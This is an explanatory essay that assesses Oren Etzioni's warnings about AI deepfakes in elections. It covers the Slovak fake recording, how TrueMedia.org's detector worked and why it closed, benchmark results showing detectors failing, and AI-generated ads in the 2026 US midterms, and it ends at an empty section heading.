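# Oren Etzioni's case that AI disinformation and deepfakes are the urgent threat

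## What Etzioni warned of in 2023, and why

Oren Etzioni is an American computer scientist. He joined the University of Washington in 1991, worked there on web search and machine reading (software that extracts facts from ordinary text), and is now professor emeritus. In 2013 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, picked him as the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. He held the post until late 2022, according to The Conference Board's short biography, *Oren Etzioni*. He also founded Farecast, which predicted air fares and was bought by Microsoft in 2008, and co-founded Vercept, an AI startup that Anthropic bought in February 2026. In 2023 Etzioni warned that AI forgeries could swing elections and dismissed talk of human extinction from AI. In January 2024 he founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that built a tool to detect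 political deepfakes.

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In April 2018, for instance, the comedian Jordan Peele released a video in which Barack Obama appeared to make profane remarks, until a split screen showed Peele beside the artificial Obama. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive. Misinformation is the wider term, which also covers honest mistakes. Etzioni often uses it even for deliberate forgeries.

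A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. One such video, which made the American politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk, went viral, and Facebook refused to take it down. Etzioni's father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, recounted the episode in The National Interest's *It's Time to Deep-Six Deepfakes*. If crude editing can do that much, the case for a warning about AI in particular depends on what AI adds, mainly lower cost and greater realism.

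### From the 2019 article to the 2023 forecast

Etzioni was worried about forgery before ChatGPT was released. The *Harvard Business Review* published his article "How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?" on 1 March 2019. The New York Times article *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes* later counted him among the first researchers to warn that a new kind of AI would speed the spread of disinformation online.

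His remedy at the time was to authenticate the source of a file. As his father summarised it in The National Interest, everything people do online, including emails and image uploads, should carry a digital signature by default, and central authorities, encryption or a blockchain should certify it. A digital signature is a short code that the sender's software computes from the file and a secret key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the code matches the file. If a forger changes one pixel of a signed video, the check fails, and a forger who makes a new video cannot sign it in a candidate's name without the candidate's secret key.

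The scheme has gaps. A signature can show who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. A missing signature also means little while most honest material lacks one, which is presumably why Etzioni wanted signing to be the default. He accepted that people sometimes need to speak anonymously, and their posts would carry no name to check. People also wouldn't expect a secretly recorded conversation to be signed, and a forger can present almost any fake audio as a secret recording.

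In May 2023, in an Associated Press article that KSL carried as *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters*, Etzioni imagined an AI imitation of Elon Musk phoning voters one by one to recommend a candidate. That summer he attended a small meeting with President Biden, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and several AI experts. In October 2024, in a conversation published as Madrona's *IA Summit 2024*, he told an audience that he had come to the meeting to pitch an exciting idea and left frightened. In a podcast interview that autumn, Aleph's *Oren Etzioni*, he attributed the change to Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, who had described at the meeting what deepfakes might do.

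Etzioni's best-known version of the warning appeared in an Associated Press report that Fortune ran on 28 December 2023. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," he said. "I can't prove that. I hope to be proven wrong," he added. He said that the ingredients were there and that he was "completely terrified". He put no number on the forecast and named no result that would count against it. In April 2024 he told The New York Times that there was "a very good chance" of such a tsunami, which is a little weaker than expecting one.

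By then he was also proposing more remedies. In the last week of December, on GeekWire's podcast *NY Times vs. Microsoft*, he called for strong regulation, public education, ways of tracing where media come from, and the ability to detect fakes. The 2019 signature scheme was now only one part of tracing media, and he had added detection, which he would spend the next year on.

The December forecast combined two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One was that a tsunami of fakes would leave voters not knowing what to believe. But most of Etzioni's examples involve the other, a single fake that arrives at the worst possible moment. One deepfake could decide an election even if very few were circulating, and millions could circulate without affecting the result.

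### The steps of the argument

Etzioni gave the argument in pieces, across several interviews. Put together, and with the Associated Press's reporting on social media companies added, it runs roughly like this:

1. Generative AI makes convincing forgery cheap, fast and possible for people without special skill.
2. Social media companies cut back the staff and rules that might have slowed a forgery down.
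3. Someone releases a fake in the last days before a close vote.
4. Journalists and officials expose it too late, after voters have acted on it.

The first step in Etzioni's argument had already been observed by 2023. He told GeekWire that disinformation had appeared in earlier elections but that generative AI had made it cheaper and easier to produce. Presidential campaigns had begun experimenting with deepfakes in their ads. In Chicago, a Twitter account only days old posted a recording in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor, appeared to call for "refunding" the police. Someone had probably cloned his voice with easily available software. Fortune (2023) reported that thousands of people saw the post and some believed it. But others quickly exposed the fake, the account deleted it, and observers did not think it had much influence on the race, which Vallas lost in a runoff. The case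 is good evidence that forgery had become easy, but it does little to support the claim that corrections come too late.

There was also solid evidence for the second step, although it came from other people in the same Associated Press report. Free Press, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and media, counted 17 policies against hate and misinformation that X, Meta and YouTube had removed. The three companies had laid off thousands of employees and contractors since 2020, including some content moderators. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud had marred the 2020 presidential election. Meta replied that it had some 40,000 people working on safety and security and ran the largest fact-checking network of any platform. The cuts are hardly in dispute, but how many more fakes would get through because of them was a guess, though a reasonable one. Etzioni's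 own account of social media, in the Aleph interview, was about how feeds work. He said that software picks posts by the clicks they attract, that extreme content attracts more clicks, and that true and false items appear side by side.

The third and fourth steps were conjecture, at least for the United States, and Etzioni illustrated them with a scenario. He told the Associated Press that voters might see a video of a candidate, such as Biden, being rushed to hospital. In the longer version he gave Aleph, the video appears 48 hours before the election or on the day itself. Television commentators say that "it doesn't look good", and there may also be reports of a gunman at a polling station. Some people change their vote or stay at home before anyone can show that none of it happened, and nobody reruns the election.

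One strength of the example is that it does not require anyone to change sides. Etzioni said in the same interview that very little will turn a committed Democrat into a Trump supporter, and that he thought the biggest effect of deepfakes was to undermine people's confidence that they know what is real. A voter who believes that a candidate is dying, or that the local polling station is under fire, may act differently without changing any political opinion. A few thousand such voters could decide a close race. In *Start something with Oren Etzioni*, an interview with his university's UW CoMotion, he asked whether deepfakes could sway people, or put them off voting, in elections that were already close.

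The example is weak in another respect. A healthy candidate can refute a fake hospital video within the hour by appearing on camera, and most broadcasters would call the campaign before speculating on air. A fake of a private conversation is much harder to refute, since the victim can only deny it.

The forecast also had a poor track record. Politicians, scholars and security firms predicted much the same thing before the American election of 2020. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) collected their statements, including one by Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox, who asked his audience to imagine a deepfake going viral two or three days before the vote, which did not happen. Etzioni's implicit answer was that the cost of forgery had since collapsed, which was true. But forgers may have held back in 2020 for reasons other than cost. If cheap fakes served them just as well,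 or if late fakes rarely move votes, cheaper deepfake tools would make less difference than he feared.

In the Madrona conversation, Etzioni wondered aloud whether the chance of serious interference in an election or a market was one in a thousand or 5 percent, and said he did not know. That is a more modest position than expecting a tsunami of disinformation. On that reading, his warning is a case for insurance, so an election without such interference would not refute it.

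### The Slovak recording

People who shared the worry pointed to Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 as a case in which the last two steps had already happened. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, raised the example in the December report. The following autumn, Etzioni told the Madrona audience that a fake recording was "arguably one of the key factors" in the result, "whether it fully drove the outcome or not".

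Two recordings imitated the voice of Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, a liberal, pro-European party. In the first, which came out some days before the vote, he seemed to reveal a secret plan to double the price of beer. The second ran for about two minutes and did more damage. In it, Šimečka appeared to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a well-known investigative journalist, and, according to the International Press Institute, to describe how he had bought votes in Roma villages. Šimečka and Tódová denied it at once. Šimečka called it "colossal, evident" nonsense, according to ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023). Tódová had spoken in public often enough to give forgers plenty of audio to work from.

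Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and one of the country's best-known pro-Kremlin politicians, posted the second clip on his Telegram channel at five past midnight on 28 September. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, shared it too. From there it spread through Facebook. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) found that it also spread through chain emails.

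Estimates of the audience vary widely. Kőváry Sólymos wrote that tens of thousands of people listened. Tomáš Kriššák, an information-security analyst, put it at hundreds of thousands in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023). Levine and Savoia, in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, estimated that the clips reached millions, which would be a large share of a country of 5.5 million people. The highest figure looks implausible, but nobody can settle the matter because private messages and emails leave no public count.

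The timing fits Etzioni's scenario closely. Slovak law bans campaigning in the 48 hours before an election, and the clip appeared after that period had begun. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the fake, and the police posted only a general warning that AI-generated recordings were in circulation. Tódová got the recording taken down quickly, but she told The Times that people who had voted for her opponents' parties still believed it. The law had delayed the correction more than the technology had, so a country without such a rule would be better placed to respond.

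Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, lost to Smer-SD, the party of Robert Fico, a former prime minister who wanted to end military aid to Ukraine. The suspicion that the clip decided the election rests largely on a weak comparison between the exit polls, which had put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead, and the count, which gave Smer-SD about 23 percent and Progressive Slovakia about 18. The clip appeared two days before the vote, and exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so anyone it had turned against Šimečka would already have shown up in the exit polls as a vote for someone else. Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave The Times a simpler explanation, saying that many Fico supporters expected a rigged election, thought the pollsters were part of the plot and refused to talk to them.

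Polls from before the clip are the better baseline, and by that measure the result was no upset. On 27 September, Goldsmith (2023) reported in an election preview for the website Elections Daily that Smer-SD led the polls. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, called the victory "not entirely unexpected" in *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* (2023). Valášek added that, according to his party's own analysis, it did better than Smer-SD among undecided voters in the final days. As a senior figure in the losing party, he had reason to blame a forgery, so his doubts deserve some weight.

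None of this rules out a smaller effect. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of Demagog SK, a Slovak fact-checking group, suggested to The Times that the clips might have brought Šimečka's opponents out to vote without changing anyone's mind. Afifi makes the same argument at greater length in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* and gives the fake a key role in Fico's success, but concedes that the analysis is speculative because data were lacking. The idea is plausible but unproven, and higher turnout among people who already disliked Šimečka would be consistent with the polls.

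The most careful treatment is by De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. They call the story of an election swung by deepfakes "reductive" because it omits years of pro-Kremlin messaging, old cultural ties to Russia, fatigue with the war in Ukraine, and a government that only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted. More than half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation before anyone forged a recording about it. Like Afifi's, their essay does not measure how many votes the clip moved, so it cannot show that the clip moved none. It does show that Fico's victory can be explained without the deepfake, so Etzioni's description of it as "one of the key factors" has little support.

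De Nadal and Jančárik also caution against concluding that such fakes are harmless. Studies that find a small audience for misinformation mostly cover countries where people trust the news more than Slovaks do, and researchers have trouble seeing what people share in private messaging apps. They also point out that prominent politicians helped spread the Slovak clip. Etzioni's scenario, in which an unknown forger races against fact-checkers, does not include this kind of help from public figures with their own followings.

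## How TrueMedia.org detected deepfakes, and why it closed

Etzioni set out to build one of the remedies he had proposed in 2023, deepfake detection, himself. His team began writing the software in December 2023, according to *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, an account by Aerin Kim, who led the machine-learning work. Etzioni announced TrueMedia.org in January 2024. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, funded it through his foundation, Camp.org. GeekWire described it as a multimillion-dollar project whose homepage had a countdown to the American election on 5 November. Etzioni suggested judging the project afterwards by how accurate its assessments had been and how much difference they had made.

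The team had a working product in about three months and opened it to journalists and fact-checkers in April. GeekWire reported that the team restricted access partly to keep forgers from studying the detector. A forger with unrestricted access to a detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. In mid-September, seven weeks before the vote, TrueMedia lifted the restriction and let anyone use the service for free.

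### What happened to a submitted link

TrueMedia.org's system processed a forged video in which Ukraine's top security official appeared to claim responsibility for the 22 March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. A Russian television channel broadcast the video.

To check such a video, a user pasted the link to a social media post or uploaded a file of up to 100 megabytes. On X, people could also tag TrueMedia's bot in a reply. A link to a post leads to a web page, so a program called MediaRes first had to find the video file on that page and save a copy. This was difficult because every platform embeds media in its own way, some require a login, and many try to block automated downloading. Kim wrote that some startups never solved the problem and made their users upload everything by hand. TrueMedia later dropped support for YouTube because of YouTube's terms of service.

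The file then went to a set of detectors. GeekWire counted six models built in-house and Kim counted eight, but most of the detectors came from partners, including the companies Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity. TrueMedia's *FAQ* grouped the detectors by what they looked for: altered faces, the output of known image generators, unusual visual noise, and cloned or edited sound.

Several of these can be used on a video of a man speaking. GenConViT, the best of the in-house video models, examined a sample of single frames and ignored motion, so the team added FTCN and StyleFlow, which analysed sequences of frames for movements a real face would not make. For sound, one in-house detector transcribed the speech, and a language model then assessed whether the words were coherent and fitted the facts. This check could misjudge genuine recordings, since real politicians also say incoherent and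 false things.

Finally, the software combined the scores into one verdict. Etzioni devised the method, a vote weighted by each model's confidence, so one model with a very high score could outweigh two with moderate scores the other way. The process took about a minute, and TrueMedia also employed human analysts to verify results. The software rated the concert hall video "highly suspicious", with 100 percent confidence that it contained AI-generated imagery.

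That figure was a software score, and it could still be wrong. The video was also an easy test, because it was already a known fake when TrueMedia demonstrated the tool. Newsrooms most need help with files that nobody has traced yet. TrueMedia warned in its FAQ that many quick cuts could trigger a suspicious verdict, a serious limitation for a service that people used to check TikTok clips. Kim added that compression and background noise often caused detectors to mark genuine items as fake.

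### How many warnings were right

About 15 people, including volunteers and interns, ran TrueMedia. In its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), the organisation said it had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips. People submitted whatever they were unsure about, and much of it was genuine. In the collection that the team later labelled by hand, 964 of 2,036 videos and 710 of 1,820 audio clips were fake.

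The total also doesn't answer Etzioni's question about impact. A better hint is that TrueMedia helped identify 41 "content farm" accounts that had published 9,784 videos, as GeekWire reported in *AI nonprofit TrueMedia gets real with release of free deepfake detection tool*. Those videos had more than 380 million views, though views do not show that anyone was deceived.

Etzioni claimed about 90 percent accuracy in April 2024. By September he put it at "over 90%", adding that this "still means we make plenty of errors", according to Price (2024), in *Q&A*. The trouble those errors cause depends on how common fakes are among the items checked.

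Suppose a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both fake and genuine items, and that 50 of 1,000 items are fake. It catches 45 of the fakes and misses 5. It also marks 10 percent of the 950 genuine items as fake, which makes 95 false alarms. Of its 140 warnings, only 45 are correct, or about a third. The same detector does much better or worse when the share of fakes changes:

| Fakes among 1,000 items | Fakes caught | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
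|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

TrueMedia's situation was closer to the top row, because its users chose items that already looked suspicious. But Etzioni also hoped to build the tool into web browsers and social media platforms. A detector that checks everything in a person's feed would be closer to the lower rows, and most of its warnings would be wrong.

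The real service was more likely to miss a fake video than to flag a genuine one. Kim reported that it was right about 92 percent of the time when it marked a video as fake, but that it caught only about 75 percent of fake videos. Etzioni's assurance in April that "if it's a deepfake, we're very likely to catch it" was therefore too strong for video. If 30 percent of the test videos were fake, which would fit Kim's figure of just over 90 percent for overall accuracy, the service wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the genuine ones. Among 1,000 items with 50 fakes, a detector with these error rates would catch 37 or 38 fakes and raise about 27 false alarms. Nearly 60 percent of its warnings would be correct, which is better than a third but still poor grounds for calling a video fake in print.

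### The Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark

TrueMedia's most lasting product may be the material its users sent in. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Etzioni co-authored, turned it into a test for detectors. Earlier tests consisted mostly of fakes that researchers had made themselves, often with outdated methods. This one contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people found in 2024 and suspected were fake. The items came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Most of the TrueMedia users who contributed were journalists, and the team added posts that X users had flagged as manipulated.

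Seven people labelled the items. They searched for the original of each one, consulted professional fact-checkers, and looked for signs such as lips that did not match the words. They discarded any item they could not classify. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the labels differed for 6.6 percent of the videos, 7.9 percent of the audio clips and 9 percent of the images. Chandra and colleagues concluded that a detector should be able to reach at least 90 percent accuracy.

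The team first ran freely available detectors and measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC was lower than in the tests on which the detectors' developers had reported results, by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The original version of GenConViT, the model that TrueMedia had adapted for its own service, fell from 0.96 to 0.63. One audio detector fell from 1 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

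Commercial detectors did better. The best reached 78 percent accuracy on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the detectors' results influenced some of the labels used to score them. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if they could hear something wrong and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. The best image detector hardly ever flagged a real image but missed 29 percent of the fakes.

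These results seem to conflict with TrueMedia's claim of over 90 percent accuracy, since several of the companies tested were its own partners. Two things could explain part of the gap. A vote among many detectors can beat the best single one, and TrueMedia had retrained its models on material from its users. Retraining clearly helped in the benchmark too. After the team trained GenConViT on 60 percent of the collection, it reached 75 percent accuracy on the rest, close to the best commercial product. This suggests that much of the commercial products' advantage came from fresher training data. If so, a detector needs a constant supply of new, hand-labelled fakes, which would be expensive for a small nonprofit.

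### Detectors in 2026

In April 2024 Etzioni called the contest between forgers and detectors an arms race and said detection had so far kept up. Tests published in 2026 suggest it has not, at least for video.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video models to generate 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, and mixed them with 271 real ones. Most of the nine detectors they tested did little better than guessing, and the best had an AUC of about 0.70. Human viewers recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes. The test was somewhat unfair to the detectors, because all of them were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, whereas the new clips were entirely synthetic. Still, forgers will always be able to use generators newer than a detector's training data.

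Compression is a second problem, and it is harder to fix through training. Social media platforms compress each uploaded video, and every repost compresses it again, which can erase the faint traces that many detectors rely on. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, simulated such reposting on 10,000 videos and tested 18 detectors. With false alarms limited to 1 percent of genuine videos, no detector caught more than 15 percent of the fakes. In a set of 1,000 videos that included 50 fakes, the best detector would catch about 7 fakes and raise 9 or 10 false alarms. In a separate trial, five rounds of compression lowered the same detector's AUC from 0.93 to nearly 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. The study also asked 225 volunteers to judge 22 of the clips. They were right 54.7 percent of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake,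 and the AI specialists among them did no better than the undergraduates.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) uses the material closest to Etzioni's scenario of a gunman at a polling station. The researchers had AI generate what happened next from the first frame of real videos. They too found that current methods cannot reliably recognise realistic fakes.

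Liu et al. and Shykula et al. tested detectors that anyone can download, not commercial products like those TrueMedia depended on. Commercial products may well be better, as they were in 2024, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an audit in which they also fell short on real political deepfakes.

Hany Farid is a pioneer of digital forensics whose company, GetReal, makes detection software. In July 2026 he said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). He also said he no longer trusted his own eyes. He gave no failure rate, but his statement carries some weight because it runs against his commercial interest.

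Farid still sees hope for detection in some settings. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he predicted that live video calls would become manageable before recorded files, because an impostor on a call must produce the fake in real time, while someone forging a file can work on it all day. But the election fakes that worried Etzioni are mostly files. Farid also thought the hardest task was keeping false alarms rare, since people ignore a detector that keeps going off, as they ignore car alarms.

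### Why Etzioni closed it, and what Georgetown has done since

Etzioni never presented detection as sufficient. In October 2024, while the service was running, he told GeekWire that "the first, second and third defense" had to be media literacy and suitable scepticism. He advised people to pause at anything that provokes a strong emotion and ask where it came from. He also called AI "clearly a net negative" in the fight against disinformation, although he was using AI in that fight himself. People are poor at spotting fakes by eye, so the useful part of his advice is asking about the source.

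TrueMedia announced its closure on 7 January 2025 and kept the service open through 13 January. Etzioni told GeekWire he was closing it because it was expensive to maintain, he had conceived it as a project for 2024, and he wanted to return to startups. The team had considered raising more money or becoming a business, but decided that neither fit its charter. Etzioni also conceded that the expected flood of disinformation had not come.

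Kim's account suggests that a business would have struggled anyway. A leading social media company ran a pilot with TrueMedia but budgeted surprisingly little for it. Kim wrote that platforms could rely on their users to check facts for free, and that deepfakes often brought platforms more engagement. Kim came to think that marking media at the source would be much cheaper than detecting fakes after they had spread. Etzioni had proposed a similar signature scheme in 2019, but Kim saw little incentive for companies to adopt such a standard.

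On 27 January 2025 TrueMedia released its code under a licence that permits commercial use. A week later, according to a notice on the project's code page, *TrueMedia.org ML Models Collection*, the team had not yet shared the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) because it feared misuse. Without the weights, anyone who downloaded the code had to train the detectors themselves.

Georgetown University announced later in 2025 that it would take over the project. Lisa Singh, a computer scientist who directs the university's Massive Data Institute, and Michelle De Mooy were to oversee it, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School*. Etzioni became an informal adviser. GeekWire reported that the service would be back online that year.

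Georgetown's online offering is so far more limited than the September 2024 service. Its website describes a platform for assessing whether content is manipulated or false, with people verifying the decisions, but visitors have to request access to a test version. The university updated the service's privacy policy (2026) in June 2026. The new project has a wider remit than Etzioni's detector because it covers false claims in text as well as forged media, though the platform description on TrueMedia's home page lists text, images and audio but not video.

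## What happened in the elections of 2024 and 2026

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's challengers, had commissioned the recording and later said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone calls and broadcasting, fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

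The robocall resembled Etzioni's scenario more closely than any other well-known American case that year. It came just before a vote and was meant to keep people at home rather than change their minds. But the state's attorney general called the message a fake the next day, before the polls opened, and Biden won easily even though he was a write-in candidate. The call could fool only voters who believed that the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote. Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of it.

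### The study of 78 cases

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. For each case, they asked whether someone had meant to deceive and, if so, how much the same deception would have cost without AI.

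Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. The most common use among these was improving campaign material (19 cases), for instance by translating a speech into a language the candidate did not speak. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception, in a year when much of the world voted. One of those 35 turned out to use a hired actor rather than AI.

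Making any of the deceptive items without AI, for example by hiring a voice impersonator or a Photoshop expert, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, were also far more common than AI-made items. In the American election, the News Literacy Project, which teaches people to judge news, documented seven times as many cheap fakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

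Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from this that demand drives political misinformation. People look for material that fits their beliefs and examine it less critically. A crude fake is good enough for that audience, and making it more convincing will rarely win over the other side. If AI makes fakes more plentiful, the extra ones compete for the attention of the same partisans. They also argue that the bottleneck is distribution, which AI does not make easier.

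The study has limits as a test of Etzioni's warning, because WIRED could list only cases that somebody had noticed and might have missed a successful forgery. Other collections were also small. The German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, listed 133 cases over a slightly longer period, and a New York University (NYU) archive described in CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* reached 71. But the NYU researchers had to search political ads by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the platforms' archives had no filter for it. Many of the examples they found were already famous.

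The cost comparison is also less decisive than it looks, because a forger with 48 hours left may care more about saving time than saving a few hundred dollars, and AI saves a great deal of time. The argument about demand mostly concerns persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan give good reasons to expect deepfakes to persuade few voters, but weaker reasons to rule out a hoax that keeps people at home, such as Etzioni's example of a gunman at a polling station.

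Still, their account of 2024 has held up. Etzioni openly admitted his error to GeekWire in January 2025, saying, "There wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about." He said there had been plenty of deepfakes, but not quite at the level he expected. He added that society was not prepared for "a large-scale, concerted, generative AI attack", and that its absence in 2024 did not mean it wasn't coming.

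That reply is a reasonable argument for preparing, especially while the tools are improving. It is weak as a forecast for the same reason the 2023 warning was, which is that no quiet election could refute it. It also shifts attention from many people making large numbers of fakes to one organised attacker carrying out a planned operation.

### The AI ads of 2026

The 2026 midterm elections, on 3 November, decided control of both chambers of the US Congress. This time AI-made political media were easy to find. In his GeekWire column, *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) wrote on 25 October that campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-generated ads and that most voters could not spot the fakes. GeekWire's summary of the column described the ads as the ones he had predicted, except that they came from American campaigns instead of foreign operatives.

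The $137 million figure that Etzioni used came from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. Its directors, Erika Franklin Fowler, Michael Franz and Travis Ridout, had been publishing a running count of AI-generated political ads. In May they had found 33 ads, with spending of about $20 million. By 4 September the count was 164 ads and just under $80 million, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) gave much the same figures to a general audience on 6 October. Nine days later the count reached 220 ads in 34 states and $137 million. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final spending figure more than 3,000 times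 that of 2024.

To find the ads, Wesleyan's researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for suspicious images in the ads they were already tracking. The company AdImpact estimated how much the sponsor spent on each ad. The count is a minimum, because AI is often hard to see. Franz explained in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the team caught obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back, but missed subtler uses.

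In other ways the total can give too strong an impression. It includes any ad made or enhanced partly with AI, so not all of the money promoted deepfakes. It also measures mainly the cost of showing the ads. And it is small compared with other campaign spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that ads for the two parties' Senate candidates cost $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October. AI ads in all races had cost less than a third of that since the start of the election cycle. The multiple of 3,000 is striking mostly because the 2024 figure was so small, at less than $50,000.

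Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that Republican candidates and their allies sponsored 81 percent of the 220 ads and Democrats 12 percent. Only 27 percent of the ads disclosed that they contained AI.

### What the ads looked like

One of the best-known ads targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, showed an AI-generated Talarico dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* and singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that people had viewed it millions of times. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released another ad in which Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders.

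Few viewers can have taken these for real footage. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes an Ohio ad in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown turns up uninvited at a birthday party and eats leftover cake. Few can have taken that for real either. Such videos are closer to political cartoons than to the fake hospital video Etzioni imagined. Rahmanan suggests that their makers may have wanted people to share them as much as to believe them.

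Other ads are harder to excuse as cartoons. In one, an artificial Talarico reads aloud posts that he really had written on X. PolitiFact pointed out that the clips of him reading them were fake. A viewer could learn what he had actually posted but falsely remember how he said it. Another ad shows Mike Mazzei, a Republican politician, hugging Hillary Clinton under the words "Clinton Lover". A hug between two politicians doesn't look absurd, so a viewer could easily take the image for an old photograph.

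The midterms confirm part of Etzioni's 2023 warning. Convincing forgery became cheap enough for ordinary campaigns to use routinely, and many did so without telling viewers. But the ads had sponsors and budgets, and the sponsors' opponents had weeks to answer them. The $187 million of campaign advertising is therefore not evidence for the most alarming part of his argument, the anonymous hoax released on the eve of the vote.

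Foreign operations also continued. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) cites an expert who said the copy was authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The stories were disinformation in the full sense, but they were written articles, which a deepfake detector for video and audio would not have caught.

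### Whether the ads moved voters

There is no good evidence yet that the AI ads changed the result of any race. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026), a report by New York University's Center on Technology Policy found that current evidence does not establish whether "political slopaganda", its name for AI political material that is obviously artificial, affects elections. The report suggested that campaigns may get more from it in donations and turnout than in changed preferences. Bode and Groome (2026) still counted the technology's effectiveness among the open questions in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, published on 19 November, after the vote.

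A campaign's willingness to pay for an AI ad shows only that its staff thought the ad might help. Research on ordinary ads gives some reason to expect small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, showed 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign to about 34,000 people in randomised experiments. On average an ad moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point. AI ads could work better than ordinary ads if people mistake them for real footage, or worse if voters resent them.

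Etzioni's claim that most voters cannot spot the fakes is well supported for realistic clips. In both of the 2026 detector tests that included human viewers, people struggled to tell fakes from real footage. But the clips were chosen to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence about whether voters can spot fakes like the one of Talarico in a dress. Asking a chatbot does not help much. Ahmed reported that when the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even ones they had created themselves.

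A deepfake may influence people even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many viewers who had been explicitly warned that the video was fake still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The effect may be weaker outside an experiment, in attack ads about politicians whom voters already know. Even so, the finding is a reason not to dismiss the caricatures as harmless just because they are obviously artificial.

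### The liar's dividend

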